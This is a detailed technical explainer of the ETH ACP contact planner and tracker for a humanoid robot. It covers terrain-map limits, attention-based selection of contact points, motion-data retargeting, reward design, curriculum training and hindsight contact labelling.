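A height map can represent a leaning ladder but not a vertical one. On a ladder at 60° with rungs 25 cm apart along the rails, neighbouring rungs are 12.5 cm apart horizontally and fall into different cells. On a vertical ladder, all the rungs fall into the same cells, so only the highest remains. The ladders in the ETH training lean at 50° to 65°. Stairs without risers can cause a similar problem where the treads overlap. In *Real-time Multi-Plane Segmentation Based on GPU Accelerated High-Resolution 3D Voxel Mapping* (2025), a legged robot failed on such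 stairs with a height map but managed them with a full 3-D map.

The scanner also makes it hard to map a bar for the robot to hang from. A bar at 1.8 m is 0.6 m above the scanner. The beams rise by at most 7°, so they can reach the bar only from at least about 4.9 m away, but the mapped area ends at 3 m. Even if the bar were mapped, it would look like a wall 1.8 m high.

Full 3-D maps avoid these problems but are much larger. *ADAPT* (2026) lists height maps with 96 to 225 cells and a 3-D grid with 40,960, although the grid has twice the resolution. *PASSAGE* (2026) compromises by using three heights per position. *REACH* (2026), whose humanoid crawls through passages 40 cm high, keeps a separate 3-D cloud of obstacle points. Ongan and colleagues, from the same ETH laboratory as He, use the laser points directly instead of building a map. Their humanoid, which has hooks for hands, jumped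 up to monkey bars, swung along them and jumped down in 14 of 15 runs, but it needed a controller trained only for that task.

Zhang and colleagues note that AME-2's controller could take a map with several layers without being redesigned. The same is probably true of ACP, which also works on a set of terrain points, but it would need retraining with examples of contacts with overhead surfaces. Extra layers would still not reveal hazards with almost no height. *What the Elevation Map Cannot See* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which a phone and a water spill on the floor did not show up in a LiDAR map, and a bottle was hard to tell from noise. All three were visible in an ordinary camera image.

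## How attention picks the points to touch

ACP chooses its contacts from the 17 by 11 grid of terrain points that the mapping system supplies. The method comes from two earlier controllers from the same laboratory, which used attention to extract information from a terrain map but did not produce a list of contacts.

### AME and AME-2

He et al. published attention-based map encoding (AME) in *Science Robotics* in 2025. They wanted a learned controller that could place a robot's feet precisely on many kinds of terrain, including kinds it hadn't trained on. AME describes each point of a height scan with 64 numbers: its three coordinates and 61 features of the surrounding terrain. A single query represents the robot's current state and commanded speed. Attention uses this query to combine the points' features, and another network turns the result into joint targets.

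The group trained one controller for the four-legged ANYmal-D and one for GR-1, a humanoid from Fourier. In simulation with ANYmal-D, AME's success rate was 26.5% higher than that of DTC, the laboratory's earlier combination of a planner and a learned policy. DTC succeeded in fewer than 20% of attempts on small stones and on beams 15 cm wide, mainly because its planner rejects such small surfaces. The physical robots crossed stepping stones and beams 19 cm wide, but GR-1 relied on terrain heights from a model prepared in advance and on cameras in the room that tracked its position.

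When He and colleagues plotted the attention weights on the map, the highest ones lay around the next foothold. On a narrow beam, they stayed on the beam even when the robot was commanded to turn off it. The network learned to mark footholds, though nobody had trained it to, because information about those places led to more reward.

AME-2, whose mapping pipeline the G1 system adapts, followed in January 2026. Zhang and colleagues added a summary of the whole height scan to the query. AME had scored each point by its immediate surroundings and the robot's state. That is enough to find a foothold, but not to recognise that the robot should put a knee on a high platform or avoid touching a pillar. With the same training setup, the AME encoder managed irregular stepping stones but struggled on courses that mixed several kinds of terrain, while the AME-2 encoder did well on both.

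With AME-2, ANYmal-D climbed up and down obstacles 1 m high and crossed an unfamiliar parkour course at up to 2 m/s, supporting itself on its knees when that helped. TRON1, a two-legged robot from LimX Dynamics, climbed up 0.48 m and down 0.88 m.

Neither controller represented contacts explicitly. They used one query for the whole robot, so a high weight on a ledge could indicate that a foot, a knee or nothing at all was about to land there. The joint-control network received a mixture of terrain features, not a target position. Zhang and colleagues also found that the weights could spread smoothly over a flat area instead of concentrating on one point, which is unsurprising because training used no contact labels. They left matching attention more closely to contacts for future work.

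The method also worked on a humanoid in simulation, where Unitree's H1 climbed up 0.65 m and down 1 m. Zhang and colleagues were less sure that rewards alone would lead a controller to different contact patterns for obstacles of different heights, such as stepping onto a low one, jumping onto a medium one with both feet and using the arms for a high one. ACP gives each body part its own query and uses the attention weights to choose a point. Its training compares those choices with contacts that the robot later made.

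### What the planner receives

Two of ACP's three inputs are proprioception and the goal command. The proprioception input has 375 numbers covering the last five control steps. The goal command has two numbers for the horizontal direction and one for the relative heading.

The third input is the terrain, given as the grid of 187 points, each with three coordinates measured from the robot's base. The grid turns with the robot but does not tilt with it, so "up" always means against gravity, even when the robot is lying on its back.

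It is hard to tell from a point's height alone whether it can support a hand, because the point could be in the middle of a platform, on its edge or on top of a thin post. ACP therefore passes the heights through two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the grid. Each filter covers 5 by 5 points, so after two layers a point's features can depend on heights up to 40 cm away in each direction. ACP combines these features with a representation of the point's coordinates, because a good edge may still be out of reach. The result is 96 numbers per point.

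ACP also computes 64 numbers that describe the terrain as a whole. Each is the highest value of one feature across the 187 points. AME-2 introduced this idea, which lets ACP take a whole ladder into account when planning, not just a set of separate narrow ledges.

### Nine queries from one description

A small network condenses the proprioception, the goal command and the terrain summary, 442 numbers in all, into a shared vector of 96. This vector describes the situation but does not yet belong to any body part. To get nine different queries from it, He and colleagues use feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), which multiplies each number by a scale and adds a shift:

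q(b) = γ(b) × s + β(b),

where s is the shared vector, b is one of the nine body parts, and γ(b) and β(b) are the 96 scales and 96 shifts for that part. The multiplication goes number by number. Suppose one entry of s is 0.8 and tends to be high when a raised surface is in front of the robot. With a scale of 1.5 and a shift of −0.2, it becomes 1.0 in the query for the right hand. With a scale of 0.1 and no shift, it becomes 0.08 in the query for the pelvis and has almost no effect there. (These values are invented, and the entries of a real network rarely have such a clear meaning.)

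The scales and shifts come from what the network has learned about each body part, so they stay fixed after training. Only the shared vector changes from one control step to the next. This is an efficient way to plan for nine parts at once, but the parts coordinate only through that vector, because ACP has no later step that compares the nine targets with each other. Its structure doesn't prevent it from assigning both hands to the same spot, so it has to learn from examples not to do so.

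### From weights to contacts

The attention module has 32 heads, which are separate comparisons running side by side. Each head works with three numbers from the query and three from the key, since 96 / 32 = 3. He and colleagues describe the module in words. In the standard form of attention, the weight of point i for body part b is

α(b, i) = average over m of [ exp(zₘ(b, i)) / Σⱼ exp(zₘ(b, j)) ],

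with zₘ(b, i) = qₘ(b) · kₘ(i) / √3.

Here m is the head, qₘ(b) is that head's part of the query, and kₘ(i) is its part of the key for point i, both after a learned linear transformation. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, and dividing by √3 keeps the scores z in a moderate range. The fraction is the softmax, and its sum over j covers all 187 points. Averaging over heads is an assumption, though it is the usual default.

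ACP then takes the k points with the highest weights and uses their weighted average as the target. He and colleagues set k to 1 in their quantitative evaluations, so the target is the point with the highest weight. Using one point avoids averages that fall in empty space. On a ladder, for example, if a point on a rung 40 cm above the floor had a weight of 60% and a point on the floor had 40%, the average would be 24 cm above the floor, where there is nothing to hold on to.

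The same problem affects a network that outputs coordinates directly. If the robot reaches for one rung in half of the training examples and for the next rung in the other half, the position with the smallest average squared error lies between the two. ACP chooses from observed points, so it can pick either rung but never the empty space between them. It can still pick a bad point, such as the floor behind the ladder.

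Attention always gives some point the highest weight, even when the body part should not touch anything. A separate part of the network therefore estimates the probability that each body part will make a new contact within 1.5 seconds. Its inputs are the summary of the whole terrain and the terrain features that attention has combined for that body part. ACP keeps the target in the plan if the probability is above 0.5 and otherwise replaces the target's three coordinates with zeros.

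Judging by the layer sizes, ACP uses about 608,000 of its parameters, or 77%, to decide whether a body part should touch something. The attention module, which picks where it should touch, accounts for less than 5%. Parameter counts are a poor measure of difficulty, so this doesn't necessarily mean the first decision is harder.

The tracker receives only the 27 coordinates and not the probabilities, so a probability of 0.51 has the same effect as one of 0.99. A limb gets zeros whenever it makes no new contact, so the tracker receives the same target for a foot that will stay planted for the next 1.5 seconds as for a hand hanging in the air. The plan also doesn't include an order, so if the right hand and the left foot both have targets, the tracker has to determine which should move first.

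### A hand and an elbow on a ladder

In this example, a G1 is partway up a ladder that leans at 60°, with rungs 4 cm wide and 25 cm apart along the rails. All the numbers are invented, and the example treats the 32 heads as one to keep the arithmetic short.

The right hand is free. One grid point lies on a rung 40 cm in front of the robot's base, 20 cm to the right and 40 cm up. Another lies on the rung below, 30 cm in front and 18 cm up. A third is on the floor. Attention gives the point on the upper rung a score of 5, the point on the lower rung 3, the floor point 1, and each of the other 184 points −2.

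The exponentials are about 148 for the upper rung, 20 for the lower one and 2.7 for the floor point. The other points contribute only 0.14 each, but together they add another 25. The total is about 196, which gives these weights:

| Terrain point | Score | Weight for the right hand |
|---|---|---|
| Upper rung | 5 | 0.76 |
| Lower rung | 3 | 0.10 |
| Floor | 1 | 0.01 |
| All other points together | −2 each | 0.13 |

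With k = 1, the target is the point on the upper rung, and the other weights are ignored. If the contact probability is, for example, 0.93, which is above 0.5, the tracker receives (0.40, −0.20, 0.40) for the right hand, in metres forward, left and up.

For the right elbow, the scores are much closer together, and the highest weight is 0.09, for a point on the lower rung. The elbow's contact probability is only 0.04, so the tracker receives (0, 0, 0) instead of a contact point. This cannot be mistaken for a real target, because (0, 0, 0) is inside the robot. If ACP had to choose a contact for every body part, the robot would try to put its elbow on the lower rung.

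### The precision of a 10 cm grid

Any place inside the grid is at most 5 cm from the nearest point in each direction, or about 7 cm diagonally. This matters little on the top of a box or along a rung, because a hand can usually rest a few centimetres further left or right. Across a 4 cm rung, the error is small whenever the rung is available, because any point on it is within 2 cm of its centre line.

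The greater problem is that a rung may have no grid point on it. In the ladder example, neighbouring rungs are 12.5 cm apart horizontally. If the robot faces the ladder squarely and the two lower rungs are centred 28.5 and 41 cm ahead, they cover the grid rows at 30 and 40 cm. The next two, at 53.5 and 66 cm, fall between rows, so ACP cannot choose them even if they are clear in the 3 cm map. After the robot moves 2 cm forward, the rung that was at 53.5 cm covers the row at 50 cm and becomes available, while the lowest of the four no longer covers a row and becomes unavailable.

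The AME paper's guideline is stricter. For a map with 10 cm spacing, He and colleagues kept their stepping stones wider than 10 cm, so every stone was sure to contain a point. The ETH system lacks this guarantee on ladders and relies on movement and frequent replanning. A robot moving at 0.3 m/s shifts its grid by 10 cm in a third of a second, or about 17 control steps, so a rung that fell between points should soon contain one. A robot that is stuck and barely moving has fewer chances to detect the rung.

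Choosing a single point also makes the target shift as the robot moves. The grid moves with the robot, so a target on a flat surface moves forward too, until a different point gets the highest weight and the target jumps back by 10 cm. The tracker has to tolerate these shifts. During its training, He and colleagues add random errors of up to 10 cm, the spacing of the grid, to each coordinate of the contact targets, so the tracker cannot rely on a target being exact to the centimetre. It can also use its own height scan to correct the final approach. For precision, ACP therefore mainly has to pick the right rung or stone, while the tracker handles the fine placement.

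### How the goal changes the plan

The same box can be a seat, a step or an obstacle. He and colleagues demonstrate this in simulation by changing the position and heading of the goal:

| Goal | Box | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Behind the robot, facing forward | Suitable as a seat | Sits down |
| On top of the box, facing forward | Low | Steps up |
| On top of the box, facing forward | Too high for a step | Climbs with the help of its hands |
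| On top of the box, facing left or right | Needs climbing | Turns and climbs up sideways |
| Farther across the top | Needs climbing | Climbs up, crawls forward and stands up |
| On the far side | Needs climbing | Climbs up, crawls across and steps down |

The robot receives no command to sit or climb. A goal in front and a goal behind produce different shared vectors, so the nine queries differ and different points get the highest weights. The pelvis should get a target on the box when the robot sits, and the hands should get theirs first when it climbs. The choice between stepping and climbing depends on the height of the box, not on the goal. Zhang and colleagues were unsure their method could discover this kind of variation. ACP does not settle whether rewards alone could produce it, because recorded human movements guided ACP's training. The cases in the table are individual demonstrations,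 so they show the range of plans but not how reliably each one works.

The goal command contains less information than the table might suggest. Its first two numbers are

d / max(|d|, 0.5 m),

where d is the horizontal displacement from the robot to the goal and |d| is its length. For a goal 3 m straight ahead, this gives (1, 0). A goal 1 m ahead gives exactly the same. Only within 0.5 m does the command begin to shrink, for example to (0.4, 0) at a distance of 20 cm. The third number, the relative heading, is zero if the robot already faces the right way.

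A robot in front of a box therefore receives the same command whether its goal is on top of the box or on the floor behind it, as long as both positions are straight ahead and more than half a metre away. It starts to climb in either case. The commands probably begin to differ once the robot is on top, where the command shrinks as the robot nears a goal on the box, prompting it to stand up, but keeps its full length if the goal is farther on, so the robot continues to crawl. So the planner does not need to plan the whole sequence of climbing, crawling and stepping down before the first hand lands on the box.

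The command also does not specify a height. This is a reasonable simplification for terrain with a single surface at each horizontal position, since the map already gives the ground height at the goal. A command without a height would not be enough in a building with several floors.

### Only local goals

ACP's grid extends 0.8 m in front of the robot and 0.8 m behind it. In AME-2, the grid for ANYmal-D also extended 0.8 m behind the robot, but it reached 2 m ahead. A symmetrical grid makes sense for a humanoid that may have to sit down on something behind it, but it covers less of the terrain ahead. ACP plans contacts 1.5 seconds ahead. At 0.5 m/s, the robot covers 0.75 m in that time, which is just within the grid. At 0.8 m/s, the highest speed that the training rewards on stairs, the robot reaches the current edge of the grid after one second, and the planner can't select contacts beyond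 that edge even if they would fall within the 1.5 seconds.

A short preview is enough to choose the next few contacts but not a route. Suppose the goal is behind a high wall whose only doorway is 1.5 m to the left. The grid extends just 0.5 m to each side, so it does not include the doorway, and the goal command points straight at the wall. ACP has no memory of places it has passed and cannot compare a detour with the direct line, so someone has to put an intermediate goal, or waypoint, in the doorway first.

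He and colleagues' simulated tests included two composite courses and two unstructured terrains. On the composite courses, a single goal was enough for the robot to get through several obstacles in a row. On the unstructured terrains, the researchers placed intermediate waypoints by hand. The robot still chose its own contacts between waypoints, but a person had already decided which way was passable. The researchers consider global navigation outside the scope of the work and suggest that a separate planner could set the goals in future.

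Such a planner could start from the height map the robot already builds, which extends 3 m in front of and behind it. It could output just a series of positions and headings, because ACP needs nothing else. But it would have to know what the robot can climb. Otherwise it might rule out routes over boxes that the G1 can climb, or send the robot to places where ACP can't find a good contact.

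## How the body learns to reach the chosen contacts

A contact plan specifies where the robot should touch the terrain, but not how it should move to get there. To put a hand on the next rung of a ladder, the robot has to shift its weight, free the arm and keep its knees clear of the ladder, which requires coordinating 23 joints. The tracker learns this coordination from 13.2 minutes of example movements, before the planner exists.

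### Where the 13.2 minutes come from

Only some of the examples are recordings of people, although He and colleagues describe them as human motion data. The clips of stairs, ladders and sitting down come from Mixamo, Adobe's online library of animations for digital characters, most of which began as motion capture. The clips of walking and getting up come from LAFAN, a public motion-capture data set. The box climbs come from *OmniRetarget* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an Amazon project that recorded people on platforms and fitted their movements to the G1.

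The vaults come from *Kimodo* (Rempe, Petrovich and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA model that generates movements from a text description, so nobody performed them. It is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until a plausible movement remains. The user can also specify details such as where a hand should be at a given moment. Rempe and colleagues trained the model on 700 hours of motion capture from 170 people, and one version generates movements directly for the G1's joints.

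The clips for stepping stones, beams and other sparse terrain show a robot. He et al. list the source of these clips as an "AME policy" and cite *Global-Local Attention Decomposition for Terrain Encoding in Humanoid Perceptive Locomotion* (Fu, Zhang et al., 2026). That paper presents a walking controller for the G1 and also trains the older AME design for comparison. Whichever policy produced the clips, it learned by reinforcement learning in simulation.

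| Movement | Source | Origin | Retargeted by the ETH group | Contacts labelled by the ETH group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, ladders, sitting down | Mixamo | Character animation | Yes | Yes |
| Walking, getting up | LAFAN | Motion capture | Yes | Yes |
| Box climbing | OmniRetarget | Motion capture, already fitted to the G1 | No | Yes |
| Vaulting | Kimodo | Generated by a model | No | Yes |
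| Sparse terrain | Walking policy | Simulated robot | No | No |

More experience therefore went into the data than its 13.2 minutes suggest. The vaults draw indirectly on about 3,000 times as much human movement, and the stepping-stone clips on a complete earlier training run. The dataset is still small to learn from directly. It covers 123 terrain configurations, so if each has one clip, the average clip lasts about six and a half seconds.

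The laboratory's earlier system, MGMT, started with even less data, about five minutes of clips. In *Learning Whole-Body Humanoid Locomotion via Motion Generation and Motion Tracking*, Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2026) expanded these clips to about an hour by changing the obstacle heights, adding small boxes and adjusting the movements to fit. For ACP, He and colleagues skip this step and leave new terrain to the last stage of training.

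### Fitting a movement to the robot

A person's joint angles are of little use on a G1. The robot's arms and legs are shorter and have different proportions, so a copied reach can end in front of the ledge or inside it. The G1 also has only one waist joint, so it has to lean from the hips where a person could bend the spine in several directions. Retargeting means finding a robot movement that accomplishes the same task as the human one.

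The ETH tool first converts each recording into the paths of the hips, knees, ankles, toes, shoulders, elbows, hands, chest and head. It then scales these paths to the robot's size. Yang and colleagues use the simplest method, which is to multiply by the ratio of the robot's height to the person's. For a person 1.76 m tall and a robot 1.32 m tall, the ratio is 0.75, so a hand 1.20 m above the floor moves to 0.90 m. The simulated terrain has to match the adapted movement, and He and colleagues align the terrain with each clip.

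For every frame, the tool searches for the trunk position and joint angles that bring the robot's landmarks closest to the scaled ones and point its limbs in the same directions as the person's. This method, called inverse kinematics, works backwards from positions to joint angles. The solution must keep every joint within its limits and the feet above the ground. For movements such as climbing, the robot must also keep a minimum distance from boxes, stairs and rungs wherever its body would otherwise pass through them. A further term favours solutions close to the previous frame, because two very different arm postures can put the hand in the same place and the arm would otherwise jump between them.

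OmniRetarget uses similar constraints but a different measure of similarity. It connects points on the body with points on the surrounding surfaces to form a mesh, and describes each point by its position relative to its neighbours:

L(p) = p − average of the neighbouring points.

The program then looks for the robot posture that changes these values least. Suppose a person's hand rests on a box, and its neighbours are two points on the box and the elbow, 30 cm higher. Counting only heights, L is 0 − (0 + 0 + 30)/3 = −10 cm. If the robot's hand rests on the box with the elbow 24 cm above it, L is −8 cm. If the hand hovers 5 cm above the box with the elbow at 29 cm, L is about −4.7 cm. The touching posture is closer to the original, so the method tends to preserve contact even though the arm has a different length. (The numbers are invented.)

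Yang and colleagues tested how much this matters by training policies with identical settings on references from four retargeting methods. On movements over terrain, the policies failed completely on one movement with OmniRetarget's references, on four with GMR's, and on nearly half with those of the other two methods. OmniRetarget's references kept the intended contacts 72% of the time, compared with 67% for GMR's and less than 50% for the other two. Policies thus tended to learn better from references with better contact, but four methods are too few to separate contact from other differences in quality, such as how often the robot's body cut through the terrain.

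Retargeting deals only with geometry. A clip can respect every joint limit and still require more torque than the motors can produce, or leave the robot off balance. For MGMT, Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a policy to follow the retargeted clips and used recordings of that policy as the final data. He and colleagues cite the MGMT pipeline for their own retargeting but describe only the geometric part. The tracker has to resolve any remaining physical errors in simulation, which is one reason not to require it to copy the clips exactly.

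### Labelling the contacts

Alongside the joint angles, the ETH tool records which of the nine body parts touch something in each frame, which object they touch, and where. It finds these contacts from the simulated geometry of the robot and the terrain, so the labels describe the adapted movement rather than the original performer's. This is useful when retargeting has shifted a hand or lost a contact.

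The labels also add contact information that the sources lack. Kimodo's description of a movement, for example, has contact values only for the heels and toes, but a vault depends on the hands. Only the sparse-terrain clips skipped the labelling tool. They come from a simulated walking robot, so the simulator could presumably supply the foot contacts directly.

### The tracker's inputs, outputs and size

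At each control step the tracker receives 468 numbers:

- 375 for proprioception, covering the last five steps
- 63 terrain heights from the 9 by 7 grid
- 27 contact coordinates, three for each body part
- 3 for the goal command

The tracker is a multilayer perceptron, a basic kind of neural network. Each unit computes a weighted sum of all the values from the previous layer and adds a constant called a bias. The three hidden layers have 512, 256 and 128 units. Each hidden layer then applies an activation function called ELU, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns a negative value x into eˣ − 1, so −2 becomes about −0.86. Without the activation functions, each output would be a weighted sum of the network's inputs plus a constant, and the effect of a hand target could not depend on whether the robot was standing or lying down.

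The layer sizes determine the number of parameters:

| Connection | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to first hidden layer | 468 × 512 + 512 | 240,128 |
| First to second hidden layer | 512 × 256 + 256 | 131,328 |
| Second to third hidden layer | 256 × 128 + 128 | 32,896 |
| Third hidden layer to outputs | 128 × 23 + 23 | 2,967 |
| Total | | 407,319 |

Adding the planner's 786,993 parameters brings the total to 1,194,312. At four bytes each, they take up less than 5 MB, about the size of a phone photo.

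The 23 outputs set new joint targets for the PD controllers 50 times a second. An output of 2 for a knee is multiplied by a fixed factor of 0.25, which puts the knee's target 0.5 radians (about 29°) from its default angle.

MGMT's tracker produces the same kind of output but receives a much more detailed command. At every step it gets 79 numbers from a reference motion: the trunk's speed and rotation rate, the angle and speed of every joint, and the positions of nine body parts. The ETH tracker has to use the contact target, the terrain and the robot's current posture to determine how far to bend the elbow.

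### Rewards in the first training stage

In the first of three training stages, the contacts come straight from the clips. If they have the same form as the plans that ACP later produces, the target for a hand that lands on a rung at second 4 of a clip appears in the input at second 2.5 and stays there until the hand lands. Its coordinates change as the robot moves. The goal command also comes from the clip and gives the direction and relative heading of the reference robot at a randomly chosen moment 0.5 to 1.5 seconds ahead.

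The reward compares the simulated robot with the clip at the same moment:

| What the reward compares | Weight |
|---|---|
| Position and orientation of the trunk | 3.0 |
| Speed and rotation rate of the trunk | 1.0 |
| Joint angles | 2.5 |
| Joint speeds | 0.5 |
| Positions of the nine body parts relative to the trunk | 2.0 |
| Positions of the nine body parts in the world | 1.0 |
| Which body parts are touching something | 5.0 |

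Apart from the contact comparison in the last row, the terms all have the same basic form:

weight × exp(−squared error / squared tolerance).

A perfect match receives the full weight, and the reward falls smoothly as the error grows. If all 23 joints are 0.3 radians (17°) away from the clip, the joint-angle term is still about 60% of its maximum. The tracker can therefore change the movement considerably to keep its balance without losing most of its reward.

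The wide tolerance also means that the position terms barely penalize imprecise contact. Suppose the robot matches the clip except that one hand is 10 cm from its rung. The squared error is 0.01 m² and the tolerance is 1 m, so each position term falls by only 1%. Together they fall by 0.03 points, even though the hand is holding nothing.

The contact term closes this gap. It is

5 × (1/9) × sum over the nine body parts of [touching × (2 × wanted − 1)],

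where "touching" is 1 if the body part is in contact and 0 if not, and "wanted" is 1 if the clip has a contact there at that moment and 0 if not. A correct contact counts as +1 and an unwanted one as −1. A body part that touches nothing counts as 0, whether or not it should be touching.

For example, at one moment in a ladder clip, the left foot should be on a rung and the right hand should hold the next one. The robot's left foot is in place, its right hand has missed, and its right knee has hit a rung by mistake:

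| Body part | Touching | Wanted | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left foot | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Right hand | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right knee | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Other six parts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum is 0, so the term adds no reward. If the knee were clear of the ladder, it would add 5/9, or about 0.56. If the hand were also in place, it would add 1.11. Missing the rung lowers the reward by 0.56 points through this term, nearly 19 times as much as through the position terms. MGMT's tracker has almost the same rewards for the trunk, joints and body positions, but no term for contact labels.

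This term has a weight of 5, but most of the available reward in this stage still comes from resembling the clip. The robot can earn all 5 points only when all nine body parts should touch something. It can earn at most 1.11 points when standing on two feet and 2.22 when both hands and feet are on a ladder, while the other six terms add up to as much as 10.

The contact term also does not depend on where the contact happens. Any vertical force above one newton counts as contact. A hand on the wrong rung, 25 cm from the right one, would keep its 0.56 points from the contact term and lose about 0.18 through the position terms. No reward in this stage measures the distance between a hand and the target in the tracker's input. The tracker learns to use the targets because they come from the same clip as the rewards, which makes them the best available clue to what will earn reward next.

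The trunk's position and the world positions of the body parts count toward the reward only while the reference trunk is moving faster than 0.1 m/s. This probably stops the robot from shuffling its feet to correct an error of a few centimetres when it should be standing still. Penalties make up the rest of the reward. For example, pushing one joint 0.1 radians past its allowed range subtracts 1 point, while a torque of 120 newton-metres in one joint subtracts only 0.14.

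### What the critic receives

The complete movement also affects the tracker through the critic, the network that estimates future reward. The critic runs only in simulation, so it can have information that the real robot lacks.

Of the critic's 353 inputs, 265 describe the current situation: noise-free proprioception, the trunk's true speed and the full 17 by 11 height scan. The other 88 come from the clip and consist of the reference speeds and joint angles, the positions of the nine body parts, and their contact labels.

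This makes the estimates more accurate. If the clip is about to reach a difficult jump down, the critic can predict less reward than on level ground. Training then does not penalize an action just before the jump for a drop in reward that was likely anyway.

The tracker never receives the reference joint angles, trunk motion or body positions as inputs. They affect it only through PPO's updates to its parameters. A robot climbing a new ladder has no clip to follow, but the tracker's parameters still reflect how the robot in the clips bent its arms and moved its weight. With contacts as its only commands, the tracker had a success rate of at least 98.5% in every group of training terrains.

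### Learning each clip from the end

An untrained robot falls at the first step of a ladder climb, so if every attempt began on the floor, it would get no practice at the top until it had mastered everything below. The first stage therefore uses a backward curriculum, in which the simulator puts the robot into a posture from near the end of the clip and the robot has to finish the movement from there.

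Training begins 90% of the way through each clip. The starting point moves back by 5% of the clip's length if the robot reaches the 99% mark, and forward by 5% if it doesn't. In a ten-second clip, the robot starts at 9 seconds and must continue until 9.9 seconds, which is 45 control steps. The next attempt starts at 8.5 seconds if it succeeds or 9.5 seconds if it fails. It takes 18 successes in a row to move the starting point back to the beginning of the clip.

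He and colleagues summarise this as moving to an earlier state only after the robot has learned the current one. The actual rule is looser, since a single lucky success is enough to move the starting point back. But lucky successes alone don't move it far. With a success rate of 90%, the starting point moves back by an average of 4% per attempt and reaches the beginning after about 23 attempts. At 50%, successes and failures cancel out. The starting point therefore tends to stay where the robot succeeds about half the time, so the task is hard enough to be useful but still achievable.

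The simulator also varies each joint's starting angle by up to 0.2 radians and raises the robot by up to 5 cm. The robot thus practices continuing from imperfect positions, as it must when it arrives from an earlier part of the clip.

The method comes from work on games. In *Backplay* (2018), Resnick, Raileanu and colleagues started a learning program near the end of a single demonstration and gradually moved the starting point back. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (also 2018) applied the idea to an Atari game and found it crucial to adjust the starting point to the program's progress instead of following a fixed schedule. The recent *DiscoDemo* (2026) uses a stricter test than the ETH rule, moving the starting point back only when at least nine of the last ten attempts from that point have succeeded.

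Such games give few rewards, so starting near the end also brings the reward within reach. The ETH tracker receives a reward at every step, so the case for a backward curriculum is weaker. A common alternative is to start at random points throughout the clip, so that the robot practises every part from the beginning of training. According to *Track-and-Complete* (2026), this can hide errors that build up when the robot runs the movement from the beginning. *ViBe* (2026) reports policies that became good at short segments but could not complete the whole movement. Its remedy was to begin training with random starts and gradually restrict them to the beginning of the clip.

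The full ETH training works backwards in the first stage, starts the clips at random points in the second, and starts them from the beginning in the third. He and colleagues do not compare the backward curriculum with random starts, so it is unclear how much the curriculum contributes to the result.

The first stage takes about a day on three NVIDIA RTX 4090 gaming graphics cards. Each training process simulates 12,000 robots at once. Between policy updates, these robots together gather 1.6 hours of experience, about seven times the length of the motion data set.

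## How the planner learns and moves beyond the recorded motions

After the first stage of training, the tracker can carry out contacts taken from the clips, but nothing chooses contacts on terrain that has no clip. In stage 2, ACP learns to predict contacts on the clips' terrains, and its predictions gradually replace the clips' contacts as the tracker's commands. In stage 3, both networks train on generated terrains that have no clips.

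### Labels from finished attempts

Training ACP requires the correct contact plan for every moment in the data. He and colleagues extract these plans from the simulator's record after each attempt, a method known as hindsight labelling.

A program goes through the record backward, from the last control step to the first. At each step, it stores the contact it passed most recently for each body part, which is that body part's next contact in normal time order. This lets it label every step in a single pass. Suppose the right hand lands on a rung at second 4. With the 1.5-second horizon, every step from second 2.5 until the landing gets this spot as the right hand's label, so one contact provides 75 training examples. The coordinates differ between steps because the program measures them relative to the robot's position at each step.

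A contact counts only if it lasts at least ten control steps, or 0.2 seconds. This rule excludes accidental knocks, such as a knee brushing a rung, but also very quick deliberate touches. The contact spot must also lie within ACP's height scan, since ACP can choose only from points in the scan. In a long jump, the landing spot may therefore get a label only shortly before the robot lands.

### Which attempts count

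Only successful attempts provide labels. When the robot follows a clip, it must start within the first 10% and get at least 90% of the way through. When it heads for a goal, it must at some moment be within 0.5 m of the goal horizontally and 0.1 m vertically. The height condition excludes attempts where the goal is on top of a box and the robot only stands on the floor beside it.

An attempt still counts if the robot falls after reaching the goal. The contacts that got it up a ladder, for example, are useful even if it then trips on the platform. The program cuts off the record once the robot is within 0.2 m of the goal horizontally, which removes most of what happens afterwards. If the robot gets within 0.5 m but never within 0.2 m, the program doesn't cut the record, and contacts from a later stumble can end up in the training data.

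Successful attempts go into a replay buffer, which stores past experience for training. On the generated terrains, each patch of terrain has its own section of the buffer, and the program discards the least efficient attempts first. It measures efficiency by dividing the positive mechanical work of the joints by the initial distance to the goal, so a lower score is better. For a goal 3 m away, an attempt that took 600 joules scores 200 joules per metre, and the program discards it later than one that took 900 joules. ACP therefore learns more from efficient ways of crossing a terrain. For each training example, the program picks a type of terrain, then a patch, then a moment, so that easy stairs with thousands of successes don't leave too few examples of ladders.

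He and colleagues take the labels for the clip terrains from the robot's own successes rather than directly from the clips, so that ACP learns contacts the tracker can make. If the tracker always puts its hand 5 cm to the left of where the clip has it and still gets up the ladder, the label moves 5 cm to the left. On the generated terrains, the robot's successes are the only possible source of labels.

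Earlier methods also learned from finished attempts. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) reuses failed attempts by treating a place the program did reach as the goal. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) has a program repeatedly relabel its own attempts this way and imitate them. *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning with Sub-Goal Prediction* (Jurgenson and Tamar, 2023) uses the same kind of records to predict intermediate goals as well as actions, which is close to what ACP does with contacts.

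ACP discards failed attempts and learns from the rest using the goal command the robot had during each attempt. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) proved in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* that imitating attempts relabelled with the goals they happened to reach can make a policy worse, even over repeated rounds, because relabelling mixes actions from attempts at different goals. In their example with two tasks, a single round lowered the reward by about 13%. The proof doesn't apply directly to ACP because ACP keeps the original goals.

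### The soft target and the loss

A labelled contact can be anywhere on a surface, while ACP chooses among 187 terrain points 10 cm apart. He and colleagues therefore turn each label into a target weight for every point:

p*(b, i) = exp(−|h(i) − p(b)|² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−|h(j) − p(b)|² / 2σ²).

p(b) is the labelled contact position of body part b, h(i) is the position of terrain point i, and the vertical bars stand for the straight-line distance in three dimensions. The bandwidth σ, set to 0.1 m, determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. The sum over j covers all 187 points, so the weights add up to one.

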